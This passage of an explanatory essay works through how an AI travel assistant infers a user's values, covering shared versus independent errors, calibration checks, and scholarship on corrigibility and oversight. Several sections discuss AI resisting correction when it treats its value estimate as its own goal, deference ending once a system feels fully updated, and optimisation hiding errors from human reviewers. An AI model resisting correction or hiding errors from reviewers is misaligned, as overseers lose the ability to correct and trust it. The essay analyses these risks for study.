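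Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. That advice wouldn't have helped with the peanuts, where the robot wrongly assumed that the shopper had an option she never noticed.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) examined mistakes about the type of bias a person has. The study used simulated people, partly because nobody can look up a real person's values to check an inference. Some of the simulated people were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over events, and some were short-sighted. The study then compared an observer who knew the bias with one who assumed the person was rational apart from random mistakes.

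In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a more distant one. An observer who thinks she is far-sighted concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one. If the observer assumes her mistakes are random, its beliefs could become less accurate than they were before it saw any behaviour.

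The woman might also book a 6 a.m. flight to save $50 because she doesn't think about how tired she will be that afternoon. If she did this every month, an assistant that assumed she thinks ahead would infer each time that a proper night's sleep was worth less than $50 to her.

Chan and colleagues also found that, in many of their tests, an observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one who assumed random mistakes. Some biases made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would have, if the observer modelled them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of values, the drivers who planned furthest ahead behaved in much the same way whatever they valued, so the observer learned almost nothing about their values. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, which distinguished them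 from the rest. Real people have a mixture of biases, though, and an assistant would have to work out which ones a particular person has.

### How more data strengthens a wrong answer

Suppose the assistant assumes an hour is worth either $40 or $60 to the woman, and starts with even odds. On each trip, the faster flight costs $100 more and saves two hours, so it is worth taking at $60 an hour but not at $40. The assistant also assumes that she makes the better choice 80% of the time. Each time she takes the faster flight, the assistant multiplies the odds in favour of $60 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each time she takes the slower one, it divides them by 4.

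In fact, an hour is worth $40 to her, and she does make the better choice 80% of the time when she sees both flights. But in half of her searches, the slower flight is on the page she doesn't open. She takes the faster flight in all those searches and in 20% of the others, or 60% overall. Ten typical bookings therefore include six fast flights and four slow ones, and the odds become 4⁶/4⁴ = 16 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

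| Bookings | Fast flights | Odds of $60 against $40 if the assistant thinks she always sees both flights | Odds if it knows that she sees only the fast one half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 16 to 1 | 1 to 22 |
| 20 | 12 | 256 to 1 | 1 to 505 |
| 50 | 30 | about 1 million to 1 | about 1 to 5.7 million |

The bookings are the same in both columns. An assistant that accounts for the second page predicts that she will take the faster flight 90% of the time if an hour is worth $60 to her and 60% of the time if it is worth $40. Each fast flight therefore multiplies the odds of $60 over $40 by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, while each slow one divides them by 4. Ten bookings are enough to move its estimate toward the true value.

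The mistaken assistant could notice that something was wrong, because by its assumptions a woman who valued her time at $60 should have taken about 40 fast flights out of 50, and she took only 30. But it could instead conclude that she was careless and made the better choice only 60% of the time, which would fit these 50 bookings exactly.

Bookings at other prices would show that carelessness is the wrong explanation. If the faster flight cost only $20 for each hour saved, a careless traveller would still take it 60% of the time, but the real woman would take it 90% of the time. A varied record can therefore reveal some wrong assumptions, but it can't reveal that she treats a dollar of fare as $1.25, because that explanation predicts the same choices as the competing explanations for every possible booking.

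Gorman and Armstrong give a simulated example in which learning more about a person makes the results worse for her. A recommendation system picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to maximise the chance that the user watches it to the end. This chance depends on how well the video matches her preferences and how well it exploits her weaknesses, such as susceptibility to cliff-hangers. A system that knew her preferences from the start did less harm at first than the other systems with this goal, but it did more harm as it discovered her weaknesses.

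The systems' results moved towards an average value to the user of about −2.4 per video, whatever information they started with. Zero is the value of doing something else instead. A system that chose the video she would like best scored about +3. The harmful systems had the wrong goal by design, so this was not an inference error. But an assistant that treated every finished video as proof of enjoyment would make much the same choices.

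### What language models assume about people

These results from 2017 to 2022 come from proofs and simulations that use explicit formulas for how people choose. A language model has no such formula that anyone can inspect, but recent experiments suggest it can still make consistent assumptions about people.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o, with a large dataset of human decisions. The models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do. People expect the same of each other, which may be why the models' picture of human decisions had seemed accurate. An assistant with the same tendency would probably take the woman's bookings at face value and settle on $32.

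In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found a cruder mistake. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 prompts about two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. In one version, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices are not evidence that people like Tenits better, since anyone who valued the currencies equally would take the larger amount. When the models then had to choose between a sure payment and a lottery, they still favoured payments in the currency people had picked.

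The travel equivalent is a flight that is both faster and cheaper. The woman would take it whatever her time was worth, but an assistant that made this mistake would count her choice as evidence that she cares about speed. If such flights were common on her routes, they would keep raising its estimate of how much she values speed. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because it measured the models' own choices rather than their estimates of one person's values. Newer models might also do better.

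Developers who train models on human feedback often assume one fixed level of random error for everyone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that this is inadequate for systematic biases, and adjusts the assumed level of rationality instead. The adjustment improved the learned values even when biases were detected imperfectly, which agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that a rough model of a bias can be good enough. It also risks paternalism, because the system may overrule a preference that someone has explicitly stated.

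*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and mistakes together. The decision-makers were language models that the researchers had intended to have certain preferences. Estimating both predicted new choices better than estimating preferences alone, and better than keeping the intended preferences and estimating only the mistakes. The second result suggests that the models were acting on somewhat different preferences from the intended ones. Prediction can't fully settle this, because if the models made a kind of mistake that the researchers' equations left out, the estimation could have attributed it to their preferences.

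### How much a small misreading matters

Christiano grants that a simple model of mistakes works in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally. He thinks it can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Booking flights is closer to driving, because the fares and times are on the screen and the woman has made such choices many times. The encouraging experiments of Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also took place in narrow settings. The pessimist's argument applies better to an assistant that also decides which invitations she accepts or how much she saves for retirement, because her mistakes there are harder to tell apart from her values.

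Writers also disagree about how much harm a small error in values does. Yudkowsky has claimed that human value is "fragile", meaning that the loss of a single dimension of it could make the future worthless. Joe Carlsmith lists some of Yudkowsky's examples in an essay on this idea. A future shaped by values that left out boredom might repeat one ideal experience forever, and one shaped by values that left out consciousness might contain nobody to enjoy it. Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's objection that these are very specific ways for values to be slightly different. Each example removes something entirely, whereas an assistant that values the woman's hour at $46 instead of $40 has only misjudged an amount. It picks the wrong flight only when the price of saving an hour falls between those two figures.

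Carlsmith considers a more general argument for fragility, based on how widely an optimiser searches. Slightly wrong values may agree well with the true ones across familiar options, but a powerful optimiser picks the highest-scoring option from a far larger range, where the two may no longer agree. Carlsmith doesn't regard this argument as airtight, and notes that its supporters need to explain when and why the values would stop agreeing.

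The same disagreement comes up in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about Yudkowsky's point 20. One participant asks why it would be catastrophic for a model of human values to be a little off in a predictable direction. The other replies that being a little off everywhere would be fine, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in some situations. The first suggests that a huge number of varied examples might specify every aspect of happiness that matters. The second accepts that an AI could learn such a concept, but expects training on ratings to make it pursue high ratings instead.

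The assistant's errors about the woman can add up even if Grace is right, because a shared error doesn't need to be catastrophic to accumulate. If values are fragile, the harm from the error could also grow as the assistant searched more widely.

An assistant choosing among 40 flights has little room for that, but one that planned whole holidays from her ratings of earlier ones would have far more. In the dialogue's example of a day at a theme park, queues take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory. If the woman's ratings reflected her memories, an assistant that compared thousands of possible holidays would tend to pick ones with a few wonderful moments and a lot of queuing.

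## The case that shared errors are the easier kind to correct

A shared error leaves evidence in every decision it affects. If the assistant values an hour of the woman's time at $46 instead of $40, any set of bookings she checks will tend to show the same $6 error, and changing one number will fix all the later bookings. If the errors vary from booking to booking, she has to catch them one at a time, because correcting Monday's flight doesn't correct Friday's. Someone could therefore accept that shared errors add up and still prefer them to independent ones, as long as somebody checks the decisions.

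### Calibrating an assistant

According to JCGM, a laboratory can't correct for random error, only reduce it by taking more observations, but once it recognises a systematic effect, it can measure the effect and correct for it. In JCGM's vocabulary, the correction can be a number to add, a factor to multiply by or an entry in a table. For the assistant, this could mean subtracting $6 from every estimate, or using a table with one correction for trips home and another for holidays.

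Suppose the woman goes back over n different bookings and works out for each one what an hour was worth to her. The average difference between the assistant's figures and hers is an estimate of s. If the other errors have standard deviation σ, this estimate has a standard error of σ/√n. By the usual convention, she has detected s when the estimate is at least two standard errors from zero, which happens by chance only about 5% of the time. Setting s = 2σ/√n gives the number of checks:

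n = (2σ/s)²

With a scatter of $12, the numbers are:

| Shared error | Fraction of σ | Checks needed | Total overvaluation by then, at one hour a booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 1 | 4 | $48 |
| $6 | 1/2 | 16 | $96 |
| $3 | 1/4 | 64 | $192 |
| $1.20 | 1/10 | 400 | $480 |

Halving the error quadruples the number of checks needed to find it, so errors that she could easily tolerate in a single booking take the most checks to find. JCGM similarly warns that a review usually catches large blunders in recording data, but that small ones can look like random variation. At one flight a week, 400 checks would take nearly eight years. The last column gives the total cost if she checks every booking as it happens, and the smaller error costs her more before she finds it. If she checked only one booking in ten, each total would be ten times larger. Still, $480 is only 3% of what those 400 hours are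 worth to her, so she might reasonably decide not to look for an error that small.

These counts are low. When s is exactly two standard errors, the estimate has an even chance of falling short of the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, she needs about twice as many checks, or 32 for the $6 error. If she says only whether each figure was too high or too low, even the original standard requires about 27 checks. Her own judgments also vary, and if their standard deviation is $9, the combined scatter rises to $15 and she needs 25 checks instead of 16. She should also spread the checks over several evenings, because on an evening when an hour seems worth $37 to her, every check will be off by the same $3.

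False alarms are a problem too. If she tests 20 of the assistant's value inferences and none has a shared error, about one will cross the threshold by chance. Correcting it would create a shared error.

Even so, the arithmetic supports this view when the shared error is large. Suppose she checks 16 of 400 bookings. Repairing only the random errors in those 16 reduces the random part of the total error from about $240 to about $235. If she instead uses the checks to estimate s and subtracts the estimate from the other 384 bookings, the shared part of their total error falls from $2,304 to roughly $1,150, because the estimate is typically off by $3 per booking.

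That remaining $3 is itself a shared error, though she no longer knows its direction. According to OIML Bulletin (2026), the journal of the International Organization of Legal Metrology, a correction's uncertainty and its drift over time remain after it is applied. A promotion or a new baby could change what an hour is worth to her and make last year's correction wrong. JCGM recommends control charts, which track repeated measurements to show when an instrument has changed. She could do much the same by checking a few bookings every few months.

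A correction also comes too late for decisions already made. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour then matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Booking flights fits this description fairly well, but selling her house does not, because she would find the error after the sale.

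### An assistant that helps with its own correction

Calibration works only if the assistant accepts the result. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) argues that an AI system can do so long before it understands a person's values well. He calls a system *corrigible* if, among other things, it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

Christiano's argument is about systems that act on a person's short-term preferences, including her preferences about how they respond to correction. Even a system with only a rough model of her preferences can predict that she would want the model to improve. An assistant that values her hour at $20 and one that values it at $60 will book different flights, but both can predict that she doesn't want to be misled about fares and that she wants her corrections to take effect. He thinks such predictions don't require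 a very accurate model of her. Systems that start with many different errors would therefore move towards the same end state, and he calls this wide range of starting points a broad "basin of attraction".

The result is different if the assistant treats $46 an hour as its own goal. By that standard, a correction to $40 would make future bookings worse, so the assistant would have a reason to avoid it. Christiano expects such conflicts whenever a system accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals that differ slightly from the person's. He thinks they could also arise if a system's inferences about her values differed slightly from her own on reflection, and he considers such a difference quite likely.

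Christiano was thinking partly of AI systems that design their successors. A system that passed on its own version of someone's preferences would also pass on its distortions, whereas a corrigible one would try to give its successor the person's actual preferences. The equivalent for the travel assistant is to consult the woman whenever it revises its notes about her, rather than build on the previous revision. Christiano's argument is informal, and he grants that some small changes would take a system out of the basin and that corrigibility learned in training doesn't by itself protect against failures of reliability.

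Being willing to accept corrections doesn't help an assistant find its errors either. An assistant that values her time at $41.20 an hour would still need about 400 checks to learn that the right figure is $40. It could reduce that number by averaging several estimates for each booking and asking her about the most informative trips. If this halved the scatter to $6, 100 checks would be enough.

### Whether people's own values correct themselves

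The person making the corrections may be wrong too. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, gives examples of people who overweight the values of a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs or prefer advisers who agree with them. A corrigible system would serve these distorted preferences. If the woman corrected every booking to match her offhand answer of $50, a perfectly corrigible assistant would move from $46 to $50, and its error would grow from $6 to $10.

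For corrigibility to end well, human values would need their own basin of attraction, in which people's mistakes about their values tend to correct themselves. But Dai points out that such a basin would also help an AI that tried to learn human values directly and got them slightly wrong. Corrigibility would then lose much of its claimed advantage.

One commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. People are less likely to be wrong about broad principles of thinking than about specific values, and sound principles can expose specific mistakes, so a careful enough process might remove errors faster than it introduces them. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, since almost nobody was studying the question. Another commenter thought corrigibility at least avoids locking in a wrong guess. The reply was that people who don't want to hear counterarguments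 can lock in wrong values themselves.

A third commenter defended Christiano by arguing that every successive system would look back at the same people, so it would be surprising if they all misread those people in the same way. A shared wrong assumption, such as that the woman's bookings can be taken at face value, would make this unsurprising.

A more basic doubt was whether "true values" means anything apart from what careful reflection converges on. If the woman spent several evenings with her itineraries and arrived at $25, then $70, then $40, with no tendency to settle, she would have no considered view for the assistant to get wrong.

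### When tests stop finding errors

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, expects repeated testing and fixing to remove the errors people can detect, then "run out of fuel" before reaching the main ones. He compares this to building a cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builder can test it only on a lake. Tests on the lake will reveal leaks and drag, which the builder can fix. After that the ship passes every test, and most of the difficulty lies in working out how the ocean differs from the lake.

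Gillen thinks AI developers don't yet understand their systems well enough to do this. They also can't be sure that a fix has removed the cause of bad behaviour, because training against examples of the behaviour makes it go away even if the cause remains.

He is concerned with future systems that do research and improve themselves, and he considers this way of building them nearly certain to fail. A travel assistant is a much milder case, but the woman could give it harder tasks. Suppose 100 checks on domestic flights bring its error down to about $1.20 an hour. If she then asks it how much unpaid leave to take, it will have learned little from those checks about what a free month is worth to her.

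A commenter asked why an AI couldn't flag its problems as it ran into them. Gillen agreed that it could when the change is gradual, but said most examples he could think of are more sudden. For instance, someone who stops to think about a habit usually sees at once whether she endorses it. The discussion then turned to people who leave a religion, often in stages and with doubts along the way. Gillen accepted this as a decent analogy and agreed that a pastor who notices the doubts can sometimes redirect the process.

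In the longest exchange, about systems that treat corrections as evidence, one commenter argued that such a system always remains correctable, because enough contrary evidence will always change its conclusions. But it could take a lot of evidence. In the earlier example of the flights on a second page, the odds reached about a million to one in favour of the wrong figure. If the assistant gave each correction the same weight as one booking, she would need ten corrections to bring the odds back to even. A sensible assistant would give a repeated statement less weight each time, so she would need more than ten.

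The commenter answered that a good reasoner faced with such a conflict looks for an explanation it hasn't yet considered. Here that explanation would be the page she never opens, which accounts for both her bookings and her correction.

Gillen replied that such a system stops being correctable after some number of updates. Once it is confident that it has learned all it can about the person's values, it has no reason to defer to them. Alignment researchers call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The commenter accepted that deference would end but expected that by then the system would know people's values at least as well as their corrections could teach it. That depends on the system having the right model of how people make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that it can't infer one from behaviour alone.

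### When the checker makes the same mistake

Calibration assumes a standard more accurate than the instrument. JCGM requires laboratories to account for the uncertainty of their standards. It allows an inspector testing a shop's scale to ignore that uncertainty only when it is negligible for the accuracy required. The woman's checks may not be that much more accurate than the assistant's estimates.

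Let h be the shared error in her checks, the average amount by which the figures she gives while checking exceed her considered view. The assistant's figures are too high by s on average and hers by h, so the average difference between them approaches

s − h

If she makes the same mistake as the assistant, h equals s, so the difference approaches zero as she checks more, and she becomes more confident that nothing is wrong. If her checks average $44, she will see an error of only $2, which takes 144 checks to detect instead of 16. Her correction will then stop at $44. A correction in effect replaces s with h, so it helps only if h is the smaller error. If she judges by her past choices, which imply $32, she will find a gap of $14, and correcting it will turn an error of $6 into one of $8.

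Checking misses the errors that the checker shares. Suppose an assistant starts with 20 wrong inferences about a user's values, and she shares five of those mistakes. She finds and corrects the other 15. Her next review finds nothing, although the assistant is still wrong about five things. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a stronger version of this effect in AI systems that do safety research, in which optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training an assistant to win its users' approval could have a similar effect.

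The checker is most likely to miss an error when the assistant is more capable than she is. The UK's AI Security Institute gives the example of human judges who can't tell from reading a program whether it will work, and so may have to go by how it looks. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple methods of human oversight had appeared to succeed. They found that the methods had probably succeeded partly because the human evaluators knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

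People may keep that advantage longer on questions about their own values. The woman knows how she feels after a 6 a.m. flight, while the assistant has to infer it. But to check a retirement plan, she would have to judge what money will be worth to her at 75, and she may have little evidence besides the assistant's projections.

She can also learn the error from the assistant. If every itinerary describes the nonstop flight as "2 hours saved, worth $92 to you", she may come to think of her time as worth $46 an hour. Suppose each booking closes a tenth of the gap between her figure and the assistant's. After ten bookings, the gap has shrunk from $6 to about $2.10, and detecting it would take about 130 checks. A label on an itinerary could shift her preferences this way without anyone intending it, although a commenter defending Christiano on Dai's post thought an AI would have to make a special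 effort to do so.

If her considered view also moved to $46, the error would disappear by definition, but it would be odd to call that a successful correction.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, give a formal parallel with two models. A weaker model learns from human preferences and then labels new examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Each model in effect gives every response a score. The average squared disagreement between the scores is

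M = (difference in mean score)² + Var(strong) + Var(weak) − 2 Cov(strong, weak)

The higher the covariance, the lower the disagreement. But the covariance can be high because both models are right or because the stronger one has picked up the weaker one's errors, and M doesn't distinguish between these. Osooli and colleagues also prove that

√(strong model's error) ≤ √(weak model's error) + √M

where both errors are average squared distances from the correct scores. If the models agree perfectly, M is zero, and the result guarantees only that the stronger model is no worse than the weaker one. Similarly, if the assistant's figures always match the woman's, its shared error is h, whatever h happens to be.

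The two cases are less alike than the algebra makes them look. In the two-model setting, the supervisor passes errors to the system it supervises, and human labels can show which model was right. The woman has no such labels, and she may be learning errors from the system she supervises. The covariance in the two-model setting is also across possible responses to a prompt rather than across one person's decisions.

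The experiments accompanying the algebra are less relevant here. Osooli and colleagues tested Llama models in eight combinations of training method and dataset, and call the results exploratory. They measured the share of the stronger model's errors that it made confidently on examples where the weaker model was unsure. This share ranged from 0.2% to 46% and was more closely related to the variance of the stronger model's scores than to the covariance. The measure excludes cases where both models confidently make the same mistake, which are the closest equivalent to h = s.

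Asking different questions might reveal an error that the checker shares, whereas more checks of the same kind can't. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, makes this distinction for debates in which two AI systems argue and a human answers the small questions the argument depends on. Repeating the questions deals with random noise in the human's answers, but dealing with a systematic error requires different questions. The woman could say how much an airline would have to pay her to accept a two-hour delay, or which of last year's fares she regrets. If the answers imply very different values for an hour of her time, at least one of them is wrong, though she still has to work out which.

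The post also proposes a safeguard that assumes the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. One debater may overturn that fraction of the human's answers, and the other wins only if the argument survives those changes. This protection could fail if the debate kept leading to the unusual questions that people get wrong. Someone who gets 2% of everyday questions wrong might get most of the unusual ones wrong.

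A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the correct answers. The reply was that people can answer some questions more accurately by spending more time or bringing in more expertise. The woman's evening with her old itineraries is a check of this kind, as long as her copies don't show the assistant's estimates.

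## When opposite errors offset each other and when they do not

If the assistant values the woman's time $6 an hour too high on Monday and $6 an hour too low on Friday, the two errors sum to zero. But she may have overpaid for Monday's flight and then spent an extra hour travelling on Friday that she would have paid to avoid. The totals so far have mostly added up errors in valuation, and opposite errors may not offset each other when we add up her losses instead.

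### Why opposite errors can both be costly

In their book on inconsistent judgment, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write of random errors that "the different errors add up; they do not cancel out" (quoted in Hai-Jew, 2023, *Book review*). One of their examples is an insurance company whose underwriters charge different premiums for much the same risk. *Noise #2* (2024), a blog post about the book, explains that the company loses the customer if a premium is too high, and earns less and takes on more risk if it is too low. The company would therefore lose money from both kinds of error even if the average premium were exactly right.

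According to strategy+business, executives in various industries expected expert judgments to vary by about 10%, but at one insurance company the median difference between underwriters pricing identical policies was 55%.

The book also makes the argument more abstractly, using a table of judges and cases with each judge's usual severity and each case's usual sentence subtracted. The remaining errors sum to zero in every row and column, but they still count in full as noise because the calculation squares them before adding them. Similarly, the assistant's decision-specific errors d average zero over all her bookings by definition, but the Monday and Friday bookings can both be wrong.

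One could question whether the harm depends on the square of an error. The book also limits its equation for combining bias and noise to judgments that have a true value, which excludes evaluative judgments. Here the reference value of $40 an hour serves as the true value, so the harm can be calculated directly.

### A hundred bookings

Suppose that on each of 100 trips the woman can pay extra to save one hour. The 100 prices are 50 cents, $1.50, $2.50 and so on up to $99.50. Since an hour is worth $40 to her, she wants the 40 cheapest hours. They cost $800 in total and are worth $1,600 to her.

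An assistant that always uses $46 buys those 40 hours and six more, priced from $40.50 to $45.50. The extra hours cost $258 and are worth $240 to her, so she loses $18.

A second assistant's estimate is either $6 too high or $6 too low, with even chances on each booking. It has a 50% chance of buying each of the six hours priced just above $40, so on average it buys three unwanted hours, for an expected loss of $9. It also has a 50% chance of missing each of the six hours priced just below $40, for another expected loss of $9. The total expected loss is again $18.

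Its effect on her spending is much smaller. The three unwanted hours cost about $43 each, while the three missed ones would have cost about $37 each, so on average she spends 3 × 43 − 3 × 37 = $18 more than she should. This equals her loss because she still gets the usual 40 hours on average but pays $18 more for them.

| | Always $6 too high | $6 too high or too low at random |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hours bought | 6 | 3 on average |
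| Wanted hours missed | 0 | 3 on average |
| Loss in value | $18 | $18 on average |
| Change in spending | +$258 | +$18 on average, give or take $70 |

The $70 is a standard deviation that assumes evenly spaced prices. If each price were a random draw between $0 and $100, the standard deviation would be about $100.

The same reasoning works for an error of any size. Let e be the error and f the probability that the price falls within any given one-dollar range, here 1/100. A booking goes wrong only if the price lies between her figure and the assistant's, which has probability f|e|. When it does go wrong, the average cost is half the error, |e|/2. Multiplying these gives

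expected loss per booking = f|e| × |e|/2 = fe²/2

For an error of $6, this is 36/200, or 18 cents a booking. An error of $12 would cost 72 cents, because twice as many bookings would go wrong and each would cost twice as much on average. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size cost the same, and neither ever produces a gain, so they can't offset each other.

If the shared error is s and the other errors have standard deviation σ, the expected loss per booking is f(s² + σ²)/2. This is Kahneman's rule that squared bias and squared noise add, converted into dollars. The formula does not include the error correlation ρ, so someone who cares only about the expected total loss from separate decisions has no reason to fear shared errors more than independent errors of the same size.

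If an assistant always values the woman's time at $46 an hour instead of $40, it overvalues 100 hours by $600. This costs her only $18, because 94 of the 100 decisions would be the same at either rate.

All of this assumes that prices are spread evenly around her figure. If she always flew the same route and the extra hour always cost $43, the first assistant would buy all 100 hours and lose her $300. The second would buy about half and lose her $150. An assistant that was always $6 too low or always only $2 too high would lose her nothing. Before learning the direction of a $6 shared error, she would still expect to lose $150, but the actual loss would be either $300 or zero.

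### When the total matters

Suppose the woman now limits her spending on saving time to $1,000 a year. The right choices cost $800, which leaves $200 for errors. The assistant that always uses $46 spends $1,058 and goes over the limit. The one with random errors goes over only if it buys at least 11 of the 12 hours priced between $34 and $46, which has a probability of 13 in 4,096, or about 0.3%.

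If the first assistant stops buying when the money runs out, and the prices come in no particular order, her loss for the year rises from $18 to about $60. The assistant reaches the $1,000 limit after about 94 bookings, so on the last half dozen it can't save her an hour even for $5. The second assistant rarely reaches the limit, so her expected loss with it stays at about $18.

The direction of the error now matters too. An assistant that always used $34 would spend only $578, so it would never exceed the budget. She would lose the same $18 in value, this time because she didn't get hours that she wanted.

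A limit is an extreme case of a loss that rises faster than the total. She might hardly miss $20 of overspending but have to borrow to cover $300. If the harm grew with the square of her overspending, the constant error would do about 13 times as much harm as the random one (258² against 18² + 70²). The same applies to her free time. She may not notice if the assistant accepts one dinner too many this month and one too few next month, but she could lose most of her evenings if it always overestimates how much she minds seeming rude.

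These cases limit another of the book's claims, which Hai-Jew quotes from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, that reducing noise improves overall accuracy as much as reducing bias by the same amount. In Sperling-Magro and Fusaro's interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony recommends rules and algorithms partly because they eliminate noise, though he warns that they could introduce systematic bias. Suppose the woman can replace the assistant that is randomly $6 off with a consistent one that is always $5 too high. Her expected loss falls from $18 to $12.50, so by the book's measure this is an improvement. But her extra spending rises from $18 to $212.50, which takes her over the $1,000 limit. She might well prefer the noisy assistant if she has to keep to that limit, though otherwise she should prefer the consistent one.

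### Adding decisions and dividing them

The optimist's case relied on the average error shrinking as the number of decisions grows. The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), warned against misinterpreting this. He had offered some colleagues a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets.

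Samuelson thought his colleague had looked only at the chance of a gain, when he should have weighed every outcome by how much it mattered to him. The colleague would have a more than 99% chance of coming out ahead, since he needed to win only 34 of the 100 tosses, but he could also lose up to $10,000.

Samuelson proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way should refuse the whole series. After 99 tosses he would refuse the last one, so a series of 100 is no better than a series of 99, and the same reasoning repeats down to zero. However, Samuelson allows in a footnote that a long series may be reasonable if the bet becomes acceptable at higher incomes and losses at lower incomes are not infinitely bad. So the colleague may have been right to want all 100 bets, but the law of large numbers was not enough to justify that choice.

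The mistake is to confuse a total with an average. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss. The risk per owner falls if the company also doubles the number of owners. Samuelson concludes that insurance works more by dividing risks among more people than by adding new risks. His colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1.

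The same distinction applies to the assistant with random errors. If the woman makes 400 bookings instead of 100, over the same range of prices, the standard deviation of her average spending per booking falls from 70 to 35 cents, but the standard deviation of her total spending rises from $70 to about $140.

Splitting a large decision into smaller ones reduces the total error if the errors are independent. If the assistant makes 100 separate decisions, each committing one hour and each with its own independent error, its total valuation error is typically a tenth of what it would be if it committed all 100 hours in one decision. If the decisions all share the same error, splitting up the hours makes no difference.

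Samuelson assumed that his colleague could not drop out partway, but the woman can look at her spending in June and tell the assistant to stop. She can therefore limit the total from either kind of error, as long as the earlier decisions haven't committed her to the later ones.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Errors in a user's travel budget can offset each other because dollars are interchangeable. If she pays $43 too much in March and $43 too little in June, she is no worse off in December. Other errors can't be offset. If the assistant declines an invitation to her sister's wedding because it underestimates how much she values her family, it can't make up for this by overestimating how much she values them and sending her to a distant cousin's wedding.

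When an assistant has repeated chances to take an irreversible action, independent errors can be more dangerous than correlated ones. Suppose a dealer offers every week to buy a user's grandmother's piano, and the assistant should always refuse. If the assistant's errors are independent from week to week, and each week it has a 2% chance of undervaluing the piano enough to sell it, the chance of a sale within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. If it instead makes the same error every week, with a 2% chance that the error is large enough to cause a sale, the chance stays at 2%, because an assistant that refuses the first offer will refuse them all.

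The fresh error in this example varies from run to run, so she could protect the piano by requiring two separate runs to agree before any sale. If their errors are independent, the chance of selling the piano falls to 0.04% a week, or about 2% a year.

Suppose a trip requires ten arrangements, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and any one mistake would ruin the trip. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40%. If a single misreading decides whether all ten are right or wrong, that chance is only 5%. The expected number of mistakes per trip is 0.5 in both cases, but the shared misreading concentrates them in a few trips where all ten arrangements are wrong.

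When she has a backup plan, however, independent errors are better for her. If the trip is ruined only when both of her options fail, independent 5% errors ruin it 0.25% of the time, while a fully shared error ruins it 5% of the time. Shared errors therefore help her when one mistake is enough to do the damage and hurt her when the damage requires several mistakes together.

An independent error can also have lasting consequences if an early choice shapes later ones. In January, the assistant might misjudge how much the woman likes airport lounges and buy her an expensive annual membership with one airline. It would then have good reason to favour that airline for the rest of the year, even if every later inference about her values were correct, because the membership makes those flights cheaper or more comfortable. A low ρ among the assistant's inferences therefore does not guarantee that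 their effects will offset each other.

### Choosing the best-looking option

Offsetting can also fail within a single decision. An assistant choosing a flight or hotel usually compares several and picks the one with the highest estimated value, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They imagine three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and correct on average, with a standard deviation of σ. The highest estimate is on average 0.85σ, so whoever chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten equally good options the figure is about 1.54σ, and with 100 about 2.51σ.

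If one option is clearly better than the rest, it is usually chosen because it is better, and the overestimate is smaller. The original paper exaggerated how quickly the overestimate shrinks as the gap between options grows. *Correction to* (2007), an erratum by Smith and Winkler, gives new figures for three options. When each is better than the next by one σ, the expected disappointment is 0.54σ, not 0.22σ as the paper reported. It falls to 0.07σ only when the gap is three σ.

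If ten hotels are equally good, the woman loses nothing by staying in the one that the assistant overrates most, even if it disappoints her. She does lose if the overestimate persuades the assistant to book a hotel when she would rather have stayed at home. Suppose that each hotel is worth $150 a night to her and costs $160, so any booking leaves her $10 a night worse off, and that the assistant's errors have a standard deviation of $12. With one hotel, the chance that the assistant's estimate exceeds the price is about 20%. With ten, the chance that at least one estimate does is about 90%, and the highest estimate averages about $168.

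Independent errors have now produced an error in a consistent direction. Over 100 such choices of one night each, the assistant would overvalue the hotels it ranked first by a total of about $1,850, give or take $70. This would happen even if its errors about all the hotels it considered averaged zero.

Selection also complicates the checks described in the previous section. If the woman reviews only the hotels that the assistant ranked first, she finds an average overestimate of $18 and may mistake it for a shared error. Subtracting $18 from every estimate would roughly correct the estimate for the top-ranked hotel out of ten, but in a town with only one hotel it would make the estimate $18 too low.

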